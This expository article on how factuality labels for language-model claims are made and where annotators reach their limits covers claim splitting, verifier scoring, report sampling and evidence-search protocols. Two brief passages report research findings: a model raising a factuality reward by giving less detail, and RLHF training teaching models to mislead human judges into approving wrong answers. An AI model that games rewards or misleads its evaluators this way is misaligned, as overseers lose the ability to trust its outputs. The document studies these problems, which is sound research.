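# Verifying model claims that exceed human annotators' knowledge

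## What a factuality label says, and where annotators run out of knowledge

Factuality evaluation measures how often the statements in a text are true. Evaluations of large language models usually check each claim separately, where a claim is any statement in a model's output that could be true or false. A human annotator reads the claim, looks for evidence and assigns a label. Some annotators are crowdworkers who earn a small fee per task, and others are specialists in the claim's subject. Researchers then treat the labels as a gold standard and score models or automatic fact-checkers against them.

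All of this assumes that the annotator can find out whether the model is right. The assumption is reasonable for trivia questions and short biographies. It is much shakier for a deep research report, a long cited report that a model writes after searching and reading sources in many steps. Here is an invented sentence of the kind such reports contain:

> Fields treated with pig manure held 3.2 times as many tetracycline-resistance genes as untreated fields (Lindqvist and Okafor, 2019), so manure is the main route by which resistance reaches nearby wells.

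Tetracycline is an antibiotic, and the genes let bacteria survive it. The sentence contains a number, a citation and an inference. An annotator with a search engine and ten minutes might confirm that the cited article exists but little else.

### How annotators make a label

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early large dataset of this type, with 185,445 claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators who did not know the original sentences marked each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences they based their decision on. Later datasets use much the same scheme, though the label names vary. A claim is supported if evidence backs it, contradicted if evidence refutes it, and inconclusive if the evidence found does neither.

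In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) describe how they built a Japanese dataset of labelled claims. They collected two model answers to each of 85 questions about misleading information from Japanese social media, then had another model split the answers into single claims, with 1,913 in the final set. A search returned up to ten pages per claim from a fixed list of 1,397 web domains, which included government bodies, universities, companies and newspapers. Three annotators read the pages, chose a label and noted the passage that supported it. One claim, that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money, was labelled "refuted" because a page stated that users pay nothing. The label includes the date on which it held, 15 February 2026, because a new fee would reverse it.

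This cost about $7.50 per claim. When the annotators disagreed, "supported" or "refuted" outranked "not enough information", so one person who found a decisive passage could outvote two who had found nothing. Two further people relabelled 50 claims to validate the result, and all the label sets agreed on 94% of them. But these two received the passage from the original judgement along with the claim. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that the annotators read their passages correctly but no evidence that they had the right passages, because a decisive page that nobody saw would not have lowered the 94%.

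### Scores, rewards and tests

The most familiar use of such labels is to score models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grading model with web access that looks for errors in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts. By this measure, the share of claims with errors was 65% smaller for GPT-5's reasoning version than for its predecessor, o3. People were used only to check the grader. They judged the same claims independently and agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people had, but it doesn't report a count. The human labels therefore seem to have been less reliable than the grader they were meant to check, which makes it hard to treat them as a gold standard.

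A year later, OpenAI tested factuality on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These cases are hard and realistic, but the set misses errors that no user could spot.

Developers also use labels to train models. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked raters to compare answers from GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs each answer with a quotation from the web. They trained a second model to predict the raters' preferences, then trained GopherCite to produce answers that this model scored highly. Newer set-ups often replace the raters with a verifier, an automatic system that searches for evidence and labels claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses one such reward as a baseline, which depends on how many claims the retrieved evidence supports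 and how relevant the answer is. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes how a model can raise a factuality reward by giving less detail, so designers have to guard against this. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that training a model on human approval made people approve its answers more often but barely changed how many were correct.

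Verifiers need testing too, and the usual score is the share of claims on which the verifier and the human agree:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

Here $N$ is the number of claims, $\hat{y}_i$ is the verifier's label for claim $i$ and $y_i$ is the human label. The bracket is 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. The formula treats every human label as correct. If one human label in ten is wrong, a verifier that is always right scores 90%, while one that matches every human label, including the wrong ones, scores 100%.

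### True, supported or unchallenged

An annotator who marks the number in the manure sentence as correct could mean that treated fields hold about 3.2 times as many resistance genes, that Lindqvist and Okafor's article gives that figure, or that the annotator searched and found nothing against it. Evaluations differ in which of these they measure, and readers can't reliably tell which from the measure's name.

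Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) defined exactly when a source supports a statement in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement *s*, read as of a given time, is attributable to a source *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". They deliberately avoided judging whether *s* is true and left source quality to separate measures.

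An answer can be false even when the evidence supports it, or true even when the evidence doesn't. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings", which is false, though a page quoting the drink's advertising slogan supports it. Sparrow, a later DeepMind system, answered with caffeine and taurine. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) notes that taurine is correct but that the evidence Sparrow gave does not support it.

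Annotation instructions can also blur the difference between whether a claim is true and whether the evidence supports it. Menick and colleagues told their raters to call an answer supported if the evidence convinced them that all of it was true, and unsupported if they knew it was false. Two careful raters could therefore label the same answer and quotation differently only because one of them knew more. Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertQA*, avoided this by asking experts from 32 fields separately whether every word of a claim was correct, whether the evidence supported it, and whether the source was reliable. Around 51% of medical claims came with sources that the experts did not rate as reliable, and for those claims even full support would establish little.

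Evaluations of deep research reports often score factuality by how well cited sources support a report's claims. For *DEER* (2025), two people with a master's degree or equivalent experience checked whether the cited source backed each of 100 claims, and their agreed labels became the "Ground Truth" for testing an automatic checker. The factuality score in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) averages how well cited sources support the claims attached to them. A report that faithfully repeated bad sources would do well on either measure. In *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues object that such checks confuse support from one text with support from scientific consensus, and skip claims without a citation.

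The weakest meaning, that nobody found anything against the claim, is often part of the other two. OpenAI's grader for GPT-5 looked for errors, so a claim effectively passed when the grader found none. Huang and colleagues have a stricter rule, under which a sentence is "supported" only if sources cover every factual element and no equally credible source contradicts any part of it. An annotator can prove the coverage by pointing to a passage, but can only report that their own search found no contradiction.

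An inconclusive label depends on the search even more. In FEVER, as *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) explains, the label means that Wikipedia lacks the information, so a true claim that Wikipedia omits will receive it. Niwa and colleagues ended up with 29.2% of their claims labeled inconclusive, although all but two of the 1,913 claims had at least one page to inspect. Verifiers that offer only "supported" and "unsupported" label both inconclusive and false claims "unsupported". Two people audited such labels for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026). Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones.

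### Claims beyond the annotator's reach

An annotator may fail to settle a claim because the source is out of reach, the field is unfamiliar, or the reasoning is too hard to reproduce. These failures have different remedies, but they can look alike because each may end in a wrong or inconclusive label.

The simplest obstacle is lack of access. Niwa and colleagues removed all PDF files from their search results, so a figure that a ministry had published only as a PDF would have been labelled inconclusive even if it was accurate. Paywalls have a similar effect when the annotator can read the free abstract but not the table containing the number. A library subscription or a copy from the author solves this problem. More time helps only if the source is open but hard to find. A specialist may know where to look but still needs access to the article. Freely available web pages don't fill the gap,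 at least for narrow topics. Across the systems they tested, Malaviya and colleagues found it hard to get reliable web documents that completely supported specialised claims.

In other cases, annotators have the text but misread it because they lack background knowledge. SciFact, a benchmark that checks scientific claims against the abstracts of papers, labels the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer as supported. The abstract behind the label reports no convincing link between the disease and common variants of the gene. But it also reports that carriers of a rare mutation, found in 0.7% of patients and 0.4% of other women, had 2.26 times the odds of the disease. The confidence interval runs from 0.99 to 5.15, so this study is not conclusive on its own, but geneticists treat CHEK2 as a susceptibility gene because of other research. Huang and colleagues relabelled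 the claim as false. Access to the full paper would probably not have helped an annotator who took "no common variant" to mean "no variant".

More time helps only as far as the annotator can learn the field, which is slow. An expert in the field helps more, but the match has to be close. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists in reinforcement learning for language models to check a report on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers, and they also tried the reverse. Both topics belong to research on language models, yet the annotators often worked more slowly and made more mistakes. Adding a second annotator helped less than hoped, because people slightly outside their field frequently deferred to the first. A hard claim could take hours, and the project paid its experts roughly $30 an hour, so even one hour costs four times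 what Niwa and colleagues spent on a claim. Even closely matched specialists make mistakes. When the organisers hid claims with known labels among the others, specialists working alone labelled only 60.8% of those claims correctly.

Annotators may also have to judge reasoning they could not have produced themselves. Suppose a model states that an inequality holds for every sufficiently large prime and attaches a forty-page proof. The annotator can read the whole proof but still has to follow it, and for some proofs very few people can. Such a case is no longer far-fetched. On its *GPT-6 Astra* page, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and that it has already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

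More time helps annotators a lot when the reasoning is long, but much less when it is hard. Wen and colleagues provide an example of each. They gave people three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a 5,000-token passage (roughly 4,000 words) was correct. Even before the model had trained on human approval, these judges were wrong 41 to 43% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The answer key came from three to five readers who had the same passage and no time limit. The judges also had to contend with a model's argument, but haste must account for a good part of their errors. In the programming task, judges had ten minutes per program, and in a pilot such judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each. They would have written more with an afternoon, but thinking of the one unusual input that breaks a program takes skill as well as time. A better-matched expert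 can supply that skill. If no such expert exists, more time, access or better matching won't help, and the label needs another basis, such as a proof that a computer can check.

### One sentence through the whole process

The manure sentence has all of these problems. An annotator or a model first splits it into atomic claims, each a single fact that can be checked on its own. One is that Lindqvist and Okafor published the work in 2019, another is that the work reports a ratio of 3.2, and a third is that manure is the main route by which resistance reaches nearby wells. The third claim also needs decontextualisation, which means rewriting it so that it makes sense without the surrounding text, because a reader can't tell which wells are "nearby" until someone adds the region the report was discussing.

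The annotator next searches for evidence, starting with the citation. If no such article exists, the citation is fabricated. If the article exists but gives 3.2 for a different antibiotic, the citation is misattributed, which the annotator can discover only by getting past the paywall and reading the table. If the article does give 3.2 for tetracycline, one source supports the number. To judge whether it holds for manured fields in general, the annotator needs other studies and someone who knows whether the laboratories counted genes in the same way.

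The inference about wells goes beyond what the cited study shows. A soil study can show that genes are plentiful in a field without showing how they travel or how much sewage contributes. If the annotator finds no study that compares the routes, this claim is inconclusive. Huang and colleagues label a whole sentence inconclusive when any part is unresolved and no part is contradicted, so the whole sentence would get that label, and the score wouldn't reflect that its number is accurate and its citation genuine.

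Suppose that a verifier labels the sentence contradicted and cites a survey that traces most resistance genes in the region's wells to septic tanks. A soil microbiologist can audit the dispute by comparing the evidence for the two labels. This takes less work than finding the survey, though weighing the evidence may require a hydrologist. A review article by human specialists could serve as a standard for judging the model's report, but its authors may have made the same leap from soil to wells. Samples from the wells would be better evidence than another reader's opinion.

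## Choosing claims and splitting them into checkable parts

Before searching for evidence, evaluators have to turn a long answer into a list of claims. They usually remove sentences that make no factual claim, split the rest into atomic claims, and rewrite each one so that it makes sense without the surrounding text. If a report still contains hundreds of claims, they check only a sample. These choices determine which errors an evaluation can find, and they can change the score a lot even when the model's answer stays the same.

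### Counting supported claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern for much of this work. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, proposed a split into atomic claims, annotators corrected the split, and a second group checked each claim against English Wikipedia. The score of an answer $y$ is

$$f(y)=\frac{\text{number of supported atomic claims in } y}{\text{number of all atomic claims in } y}$$

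and a model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. ChatGPT scored 58.3%.

Sentences seemed too coarse a unit to check. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. If any error fails the whole sentence, a nearly correct sentence gets the same score of zero as an entirely false one.

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every claim matters equally. These assumptions hold reasonably well for biographies checked against Wikipedia but not for research reports, where equal weight is the most obvious problem. In the manure sentence, the year of the cited article would count as much as the conclusion about how resistance reaches the wells. The formula also doesn't account for omissions.

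### How the unit moves the score

Suppose a sentence contains five atomic claims, each right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The expected atomic score is 95%, but the probability that the whole sentence is right is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being correct, a sentence with five claims has a 77% chance of being entirely correct, and a sentence with ten has a 60% chance. An evaluator could correctly report either 95% or 77% for a text made of five-claim sentences. The 95% figure suits a reader who wants to know what share of the claims are correct, and the 77% figure suits one who plans to quote whole sentences.

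Real errors tend to cluster, which narrows the gap between claim accuracy and sentence accuracy. If the five claims were always right or wrong together, the sentence would also be right 95% of the time. Min and colleagues found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies were mixed, but nearly 90% of average-length sentences would have been mixed if errors had fallen at random at its average rate. Much of this clustering probably came from the choice of people, since the score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Errors within a single biography are less strongly correlated. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found a correlation of about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring atomic claims by GPT-4o, and almost none between claims further apart. A correlation of 0.1 would raise the chance that all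 five claims are right only from 0.77 to about 0.79. The correlation could be much higher in a sentence that draws all five claims from one misread article.

The effect also appears in human labels. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) introduced a dataset in which people labelled real-world claims both whole and in parts. They marked 48% of the whole claims as true and 20% as false, compared with 58% and 8% of the parts.

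### Removing what is not a factual claim

FActScore extracts everything in a text, which works for biographies but not for answers that include advice, opinions or stories. SAFE, a later method that checks claims with Google searches, kept this approach. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better" as a claim to verify. The paper's own extractor, VeriScore, keeps only claims that describe a single event or state, together with the modifiers needed to identify it. It reads up to three sentences before each sentence and one after to replace pronouns with names. It found 0.03 claims per sentence in fiction and 2.31 in continuations of non-fiction books, roughly as one would hope. Human raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements.

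VeriScore also penalises answers that say too little. If an answer has $|C|$ extracted claims, of which $S$ are supported, then

$$P=\frac{S}{|C|},\qquad R=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $K$ is the number of claims expected of a full answer, and the score is zero if $S$ is zero. With $K=30$, a cautious answer with 9 of 10 claims supported scores 0.45, while a fuller one with 30 of 40 scores 0.86. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims extracted from the models' answers. *Only Say What You Know*, which ran VeriScore with GPT-5 in 2026, used the median number of supported claims, so its scores are not directly comparable with the originals.

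A strict filter can discard too much. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, compared several extractors on answers from Microsoft Copilot. They had a model break each sentence into pieces of information, then measured how many of the checkable pieces appeared in the extracted claims. VeriScore captured 56.1%, so almost half of the checkable content would never have reached a verifier. Their own method, Claimify, captured 87.6%. Every extractor ran on GPT-4o, and newer models may well omit less. *VERISCORE*'s human raters would have had trouble noticing this weakness because they were comparing VeriScore's list of claims with SAFE's, which was full of clutter.

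Claimify selects sentences with checkable content, resolves ambiguities, and then splits the sentences into claims. The second stage was new. A sentence that says AI has advanced "renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context doesn't settle the matter, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. This prevents the verifier from checking something the model never meant. But it also removes ambiguous sentences from the denominator, so a model isn't penalized for writing them.

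For deep research reports, Huang and colleagues exclude headings, future plans, research questions, opinions, speculation and bare citations from the claims they check. An evaluation that excludes bare citations has to check them separately. Readers take "(Smith et al., 2024)" to mean that the work exists and supports the text beside it, even though the citation is not itself a sentence that can be true or false.

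### Splitting without losing the meaning

Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York, which can be split into one claim per state, but could be split further until one of the claims is "California exists". In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), annotators and ChatGPT split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and ChatGPT produced more claims for 48 of those 66.

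Splitting sentences into too many claims inflates a model's accuracy score. For example, one sentence called Longwood House one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. SAFE extracted four claims from it, including that Longwood House is a place and that it is a Napoleonic museum. If the praise is unfounded, the sentence still scores 50% because those two claims are true.

Splitting can also remove the qualifiers that made a statement true. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulation. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but a verifier might reject it after finding that he opposes regulation of healthcare. In another of their examples, a claim gets the right label from the wrong evidence. A sentence about Stephen Miller as the architect of an immigration policy becomes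 "Miller has been described as an architect", which is supported by a page about a building architect called John Miller.

Their test for missing context therefore measures whether adding context affects how a claim is checked. A model rewrites each claim with as much context as possible, and the system searches for evidence on both versions and labels each one. With Google search, the two labels differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims. For another 7.9%, both versions passed, but the evidence for the shorter one did not support the longer one. The other extractors did slightly worse. Some of these differences must come from noise in the search and the verifier, so the test probably overstates how often context is missing.

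Adding context can introduce errors, because the model that rewrites a claim may invent something. In one example from *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024), the rewrite gave the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera another wrestler's name, and the verifier then rejected the correct statement that he had begun a wrestling career. In another, the rewrite called Prince Daniel of Sweden a sibling of Prince Carl Philip, who is actually his brother-in-law, and the verifier accepted the claim. *DnDScore* presents this as a case where context helped, since it did identify the right Daniel, but the accepted claim contained a new error.

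Their remedy, DnDScore, gives the verifier both a short claim to judge and a longer version to use only as context. They compared it with FActScore's way of checking on a fixed set of biographies from 12 models:

| Preparation of claims | What the verifier receives | Claims per biography | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Split only | Claim | 43.5 | 33.0% |
| Split only | Claim and original sentence | 43.5 | 41.5% |
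| Split, then add context | Expanded claim | 43.5 | 46.0% |
| Add context, then split | Claim | 45.5 | 44.6% |
| Add context, then split | Claim and expanded sentence | 45.5 | 61.5% |

The score nearly doubled between the first row and the last, although the biographies did not change. Some of the increase is surely a correction, because a verifier cannot reliably check "She has appeared in several television series" unless the claim identifies her. Some of it comes from repetition. When the rewriter adds the same background to every sentence, the splitter extracts that background repeatedly. Removing duplicates from the context-first claims cut them from 45.5 to 24.1 per biography and lowered the FActScore-style result from 44.6% to 40.9%. The verifier was a small model from 2023, and a stronger one might be less sensitive to wording. Still, anyone comparing two published scores should first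 check that the claims were prepared in the same way.

More recent splitters make fewer mistakes, at least in one field. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual review of 120 text segments. Eleven had problems, five of them slight changes of meaning, and none had omitted or invented content. Correcting the affected splits changed their scores by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 across all 120 segments. Errors that small hardly matter for ranking models, but they could matter to a vet if the lost word was "not" or the name of a species.

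### Inferences that disappear

Even a flawless split can lose the inference that an expert most needs to check. In the manure sentence, the word "so" joined the finding about the fields to the conclusion about the wells, but none of the atomic claims includes that link. If another study showed that manure was the main route, every atomic claim would pass, even though the report's argument for that conclusion would still be weak.

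Suppose a section of a report contains nine accurate findings and a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. The section scores 90% if the splitter keeps the conclusion as a claim and the verifier rejects it, or 100% if the splitter keeps only the findings. Both scores are high, even though the conclusion may be the only part the reader acts on.

Song and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in history answers. One model wrote that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreement. Checking separately that Johnson was impeached and that people distinguish misconduct from political disagreement would not show whether the impeachment established that distinction. VeriScore therefore keeps such claims whole, though pages that address them are then hard to find.

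Checking claims one at a time misses some errors. In pilot work on deep research reports, Huang and colleagues found models reversing cause and effect, and merging separate facts, each of which can be true by itself, into a misleading statement. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) addresses part of the problem by scoring each retrieved passage against the full claim, on the principle that evidence must justify a claim and not merely accompany it. This preserves the link between the parts of one sentence, but an argument in a report often runs over several paragraphs.

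A more direct solution is to list the inference as a separate claim, with its premises attached: "A 3.2-fold difference in resistance genes between treated and untreated fields shows that manure is the main route to the wells." A soil scientist can reject that claim without doing any fieldwork. However, the person or model splitting the claims must recognise an argument, which is harder than recognising a fact.

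### Whether splitting helps the verifier

A verifier may accept a compound claim after finding evidence for only half of it, which is a reason to split such claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that this error recurred when a model left complex statements whole. However, the measured benefits of splitting are inconsistent. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) reviewed studies that had found both gains and losses.

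*MiniCheck* (2024) tested the simplest version, in which a claim passes only if a given document supports every atomic part of the claim. Splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's performance and cost two to four times as much. For claims about numbers, *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that breaking a claim into yes-or-no questions made verification worse, because some questions concerned side issues and drew the model's reasoning away from the disputed figure. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* offers a plausible explanation for the mixed results. Splitting helped when each part had its own evidence and reliable labels, but could make no difference or make verification worse when the evidence was coarse or the labels noisy.

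Requiring every part to pass also compounds the verifier's mistakes. If it wrongly rejects one correct atomic claim in ten, independently, it will accept a correct sentence containing five such claims only 59% of the time. This may partly explain why four checkers built for atomic claims did so badly on Huang and colleagues' deep research benchmark. They labelled 52.5% to 58.5% of sentences correctly, against 83.4% for a verifier that judged each sentence whole, and VeriScore identified only 37% of the supported sentences. But the better verifier also read the entire report for context and searched full documents instead of search-result snippets. The comparison favours whole-sentence checking, but it doesn't show how much of the 25-point gap came from judging sentences whole.

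In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) check some sentences whole and others link by link, to try to get the benefits of both. For each sentence, a model lists the pairs of entities that the sentence links directly, such as a discoverer and a discovery, and the program joins these pairs into a graph. If the graph is connected and no two entities are more than three links apart, the verifier judges the sentence whole. Otherwise it judges each link separately, using the full sentence as context. If no link is refuted but some remain unresolved, it writes a new claim from the unresolved links and searches again.

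On 2,468 sentences that all the compared methods covered, ElementCheck reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each label) of 57.1%, compared with 51.8% for VeriScore, when the labels were "supported", "contradicted" and "inconclusive". With only "supported" and "not supported", the two methods scored about the same, at 73.8% and 74.4%, so ElementCheck's advantage came from telling contradicted claims from inconclusive ones. ElementCheck also needed about 21 searches per answer, compared with 34 for VeriScore.

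The graph itself seems to add little accuracy. When Wang and colleagues chose the same share of sentences for closer checking by length, by number of entities or at random, balanced accuracy on two labels fell by less than one percentage point. The second round of checking mattered far more. In a test without the graph-based choice, it raised balanced accuracy from 55.3% to 70.5%, mostly by catching unsupported sentences that the first round had missed. Where the budget allows, checking each sentence whole and splitting only those that remain doubtful looks better than splitting everything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method only partly handles causal inference and evidence spread over several paragraphs, so the conclusions of a research report still need separate attention.

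### Sampling from a long report

Because checking every claim in a deep research report would take experts too long, Huang and colleagues had them check about 40 per report, chosen by importance and risk. A five-point scale measures importance, from claims whose removal would break the report's main argument down to irrelevant ones. An example allocation takes 40% of the sample from the top level, 35% from the next, then 20%, 5% and nothing from the lowest. For risk, an automatic verifier checks every claim first. A claim it accepts gets weight 1 and a claim it doubts gets a larger weight $\rho$. Within an importance level, the chance of drawing claim $j$ is

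$$p_j=\frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_j$ is the claim's weight and the sum runs over the claims in that level.

This focuses expensive checking on the errors that would do the most damage, but it makes the sample's raw error rate misleading. Suppose a report has 400 equally important claims. The verifier doubts 80, of which 40% are wrong, and accepts 320, of which 5% are wrong, so the report's true error rate is 12%. With $\rho=3$, a sample of 40 will contain about 17 doubted claims and 23 accepted ones, and about 20% of the sample will be wrong. Huang and colleagues found 27% of claims unsupported, after excluding the errors they had planted, but for the same reason this figure does not estimate how often deep research reports are wrong.

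The organisers can undo the distortion if they record how they drew the sample. In the example, they would weight the two error rates by each group's share of the report:

$$0.2\times 0.40+0.8\times 0.05=0.12$$

A sample of forty claims still leaves a wide range for the error rate, roughly 4% to 20%. Weighting can't correct for an importance level that wasn't sampled, so a sample without low-importance claims can't give an error rate for the full text. Checking such a sample can still show that a central claim is false, which may be enough for a reader to reject the report, but it can't show that the unchecked claims are sound.

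Risk-based selection also depends on the verifier flagging the claims that are actually wrong. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) had a model with web search label every claim in a set of answers, then had people review only those it had marked false or unverifiable. On one subset this raised label accuracy from 78% to 91%. But about one in ten of the model's "true" labels were wrong, and they stayed wrong because nobody reviewed them. Including some accepted claims in the sample, as Huang and colleagues do, gives an expert a chance to find such errors. The sample should also cover the whole length of the report, because Min and colleagues saw more errors towards the end of an answer, and Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's precision in biographies fell from 94.5%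 to 90.5% when they asked for about 500 words instead of 100.

Judging the system that wrote the reports requires many reports as well as many claims, because claims from one report share a topic, sources and often mistakes. Huang and colleagues' test set has 621 claims but only 15 reports. If errors within a report had a correlation of just 0.1, those claims would provide about as much information as 123 independent ones. Huang and colleagues therefore calculate uncertainty by report, and their verifier's lead of 14.7 points over GPT-Researcher, an existing research agent, has a 95% interval from 7.4 to 23.3. Adding ten reports would narrow that interval more than adding 400 claims from the same 15 reports.

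## Searching the web for evidence

Once evaluators have a list of claims, annotators search for evidence on each one. Searching can mislead annotators as well as waste their time. In experiments with news stories, people who searched became more likely to believe false ones. How this happens explains several of the rules in a careful search protocol.

### How searching can mislead

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments with people in the United States. In one, 3,006 participants judged popular news articles within 48 hours of publication, and the researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before answering. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and their most common rating served as the correct answer. People in the search group were 5.7 percentage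 points more likely to call a false or misleading article true, a relative increase of 19%.

In three other experiments, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Belief in false articles rose by 6.6 to 7.1 points. The increase was 6.6 points even when the articles were three to six months old and fact-checkers had had time to respond. In the experiment with recent articles on any topic, 17.6% of the people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false.

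In the last experiment, a browser extension recorded the Google results that participants saw. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points, and the increase was concentrated among people whose results included unreliable news sites. People who saw only very reliable sites believed false articles about as often as people who had not searched. Participants' own searches determined which results they saw, so this comparison can't prove that unreliable results caused the errors. Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 15 points, so some participants may have taken any page that repeated a story as confirmation.

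The results depended heavily on what people typed. About 9% of queries consisted of the article's own headline or web address, and 77% of those returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21% of other queries. Excluding the original article from the results narrowed the gap to 57% and 18%. For a false story that warned of an "engineered famine", 63% of queries that included "engineered" returned an unreliable site, while none of the queries for "famine" alone did.

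Pasting a model's sentence into a search box favours pages that share the sentence's wording and assumptions, just as pasting in a headline does. Annotators paid to check research claims may be more careful than members of the public judging the news, but they face the same problem when they search this way.

### A protocol for one claim

A better start is to turn the claim into questions. In *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), crowdworkers recorded the evidence for 4,568 real claims, all previously investigated by fact-checking organisations, as questions and answers. The guidelines forbade questions that merely restated the claim, such as "is it true that the US in 2017 has the largest percentage of immigrants?" Annotators should instead ask how many people lived in the country that year and how many of them were immigrants. For the manure sentence, useful questions would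 be what ratio the cited study reported, what ratios other field trials have found, and what else carries resistance genes into wells.

At least one query should look for evidence against the claim. Someone who searches only for "manure resistance genes wells" will mostly find pages about manure, so they should also search for "septic tank resistance genes wells". Schlichtkrull and colleagues found an adversarial approach crucial for their automated system. They prefaced each claim with the word "Outrageously" and asked a language model what questions critics would raise. Searches using those questions found useful pages that searches for the claim itself had missed.

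Some claims, if true, would be recorded in a known place, and the annotator should look there. The AVeriTeC guidelines give the example of a false claim that India's central bank had banned 2,000-rupee notes. The annotator first asked where the bank announces changes to the currency, then searched that website. Finding no announcement there is much stronger evidence against the claim than finding nothing on Google.

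Annotators should decide how to rank sources before they know which side each source takes. For a scientific claim, a sensible order is the original study and its data, then reviews and independent studies, then press releases and news reports, and finally pages that give no source. The ranking affects the label because Huang and colleagues' definition of "supported" requires that no equally credible source contradicts the claim. An annotator who decides afterwards which sources are equally credible can dismiss any inconvenient source. AVeriTeC's search tool flagged known misinformation and satire sites but did not block them, because tracing a claim to a satire site can be the best way to refute it. Annotators were asked to find a second source in such cases, but 85 answers in the finished dataset still rely on a flagged site.

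A second page adds evidence only if its author had an independent way of knowing. Ten articles that cite Lindqvist and Okafor for the figure of 3.2 amount to one source. Published model output is a worse problem because a later search may return the model's own sentence as apparent confirmation. The annotator should exclude the report being checked, any reposts of it, and pages that repeat its wording or an odd detail from it without giving another source. Searching for a distinctive phrase in quotation marks finds many of these copies. Paraphrases are harder to spot, so it is safer to follow each page's references back to whoever made the measurement.

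A date limit helps with copies too. AVeriTeC's search tool showed only pages published before the claim, mainly to keep out later evidence. For a model's answer, the natural limit is the day the model wrote it. But this would also hide a later retraction, so the annotator should finish with one search beyond the limit and record anything important separately. Date limits can also let later pages through, because search engines estimate when a page appeared. AVeriTeC's annotators were not supposed to use fact-checking articles as evidence, yet Schlichtkrull and colleagues estimate that about 6% of answers in one part of the dataset came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier.

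The annotator also needs a rule for when to stop. AVeriTeC's annotators gave a verdict once their questions and answers supported one, or after at least ten minutes without enough evidence. Research claims need more time, and a reasonable rule is to stop when the evidence covers every part of the claim and an honest search for contrary evidence has found none. Failing that, the annotator can stop when two differently worded queries in a row return nothing new, or when the time budget runs out. The record should state which of these ended the search, so that whoever assigns the label knows whether the annotator had exhausted the sources or had just run out of time.

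AVeriTeC's records contain each question, its answer and a link, with a copy of the page saved in the Internet Archive in case the original disappears. The guidelines preferred answers copied word for word from the source, and they told annotators to keep unanswerable questions instead of deleting them. An invented record for the manure sentence might look like this:

| Question | Query | Answer |
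|---|---|---|
| What ratio did the cited study report? | Title of the article | 3.2 for tetracycline, from the table of gene counts |
| What have other field trials found? | pig manure tetracycline resistance soil trial | Ratios of 1.8 and 4.1 in two trials |
| What else carries these genes into wells? | septic tank antibiotic resistance groundwater | Septic tanks, according to one regional survey |
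| How much do the fields contribute? | resistance genes manure runoff wells, plus the region's name | No answer found in 40 minutes |

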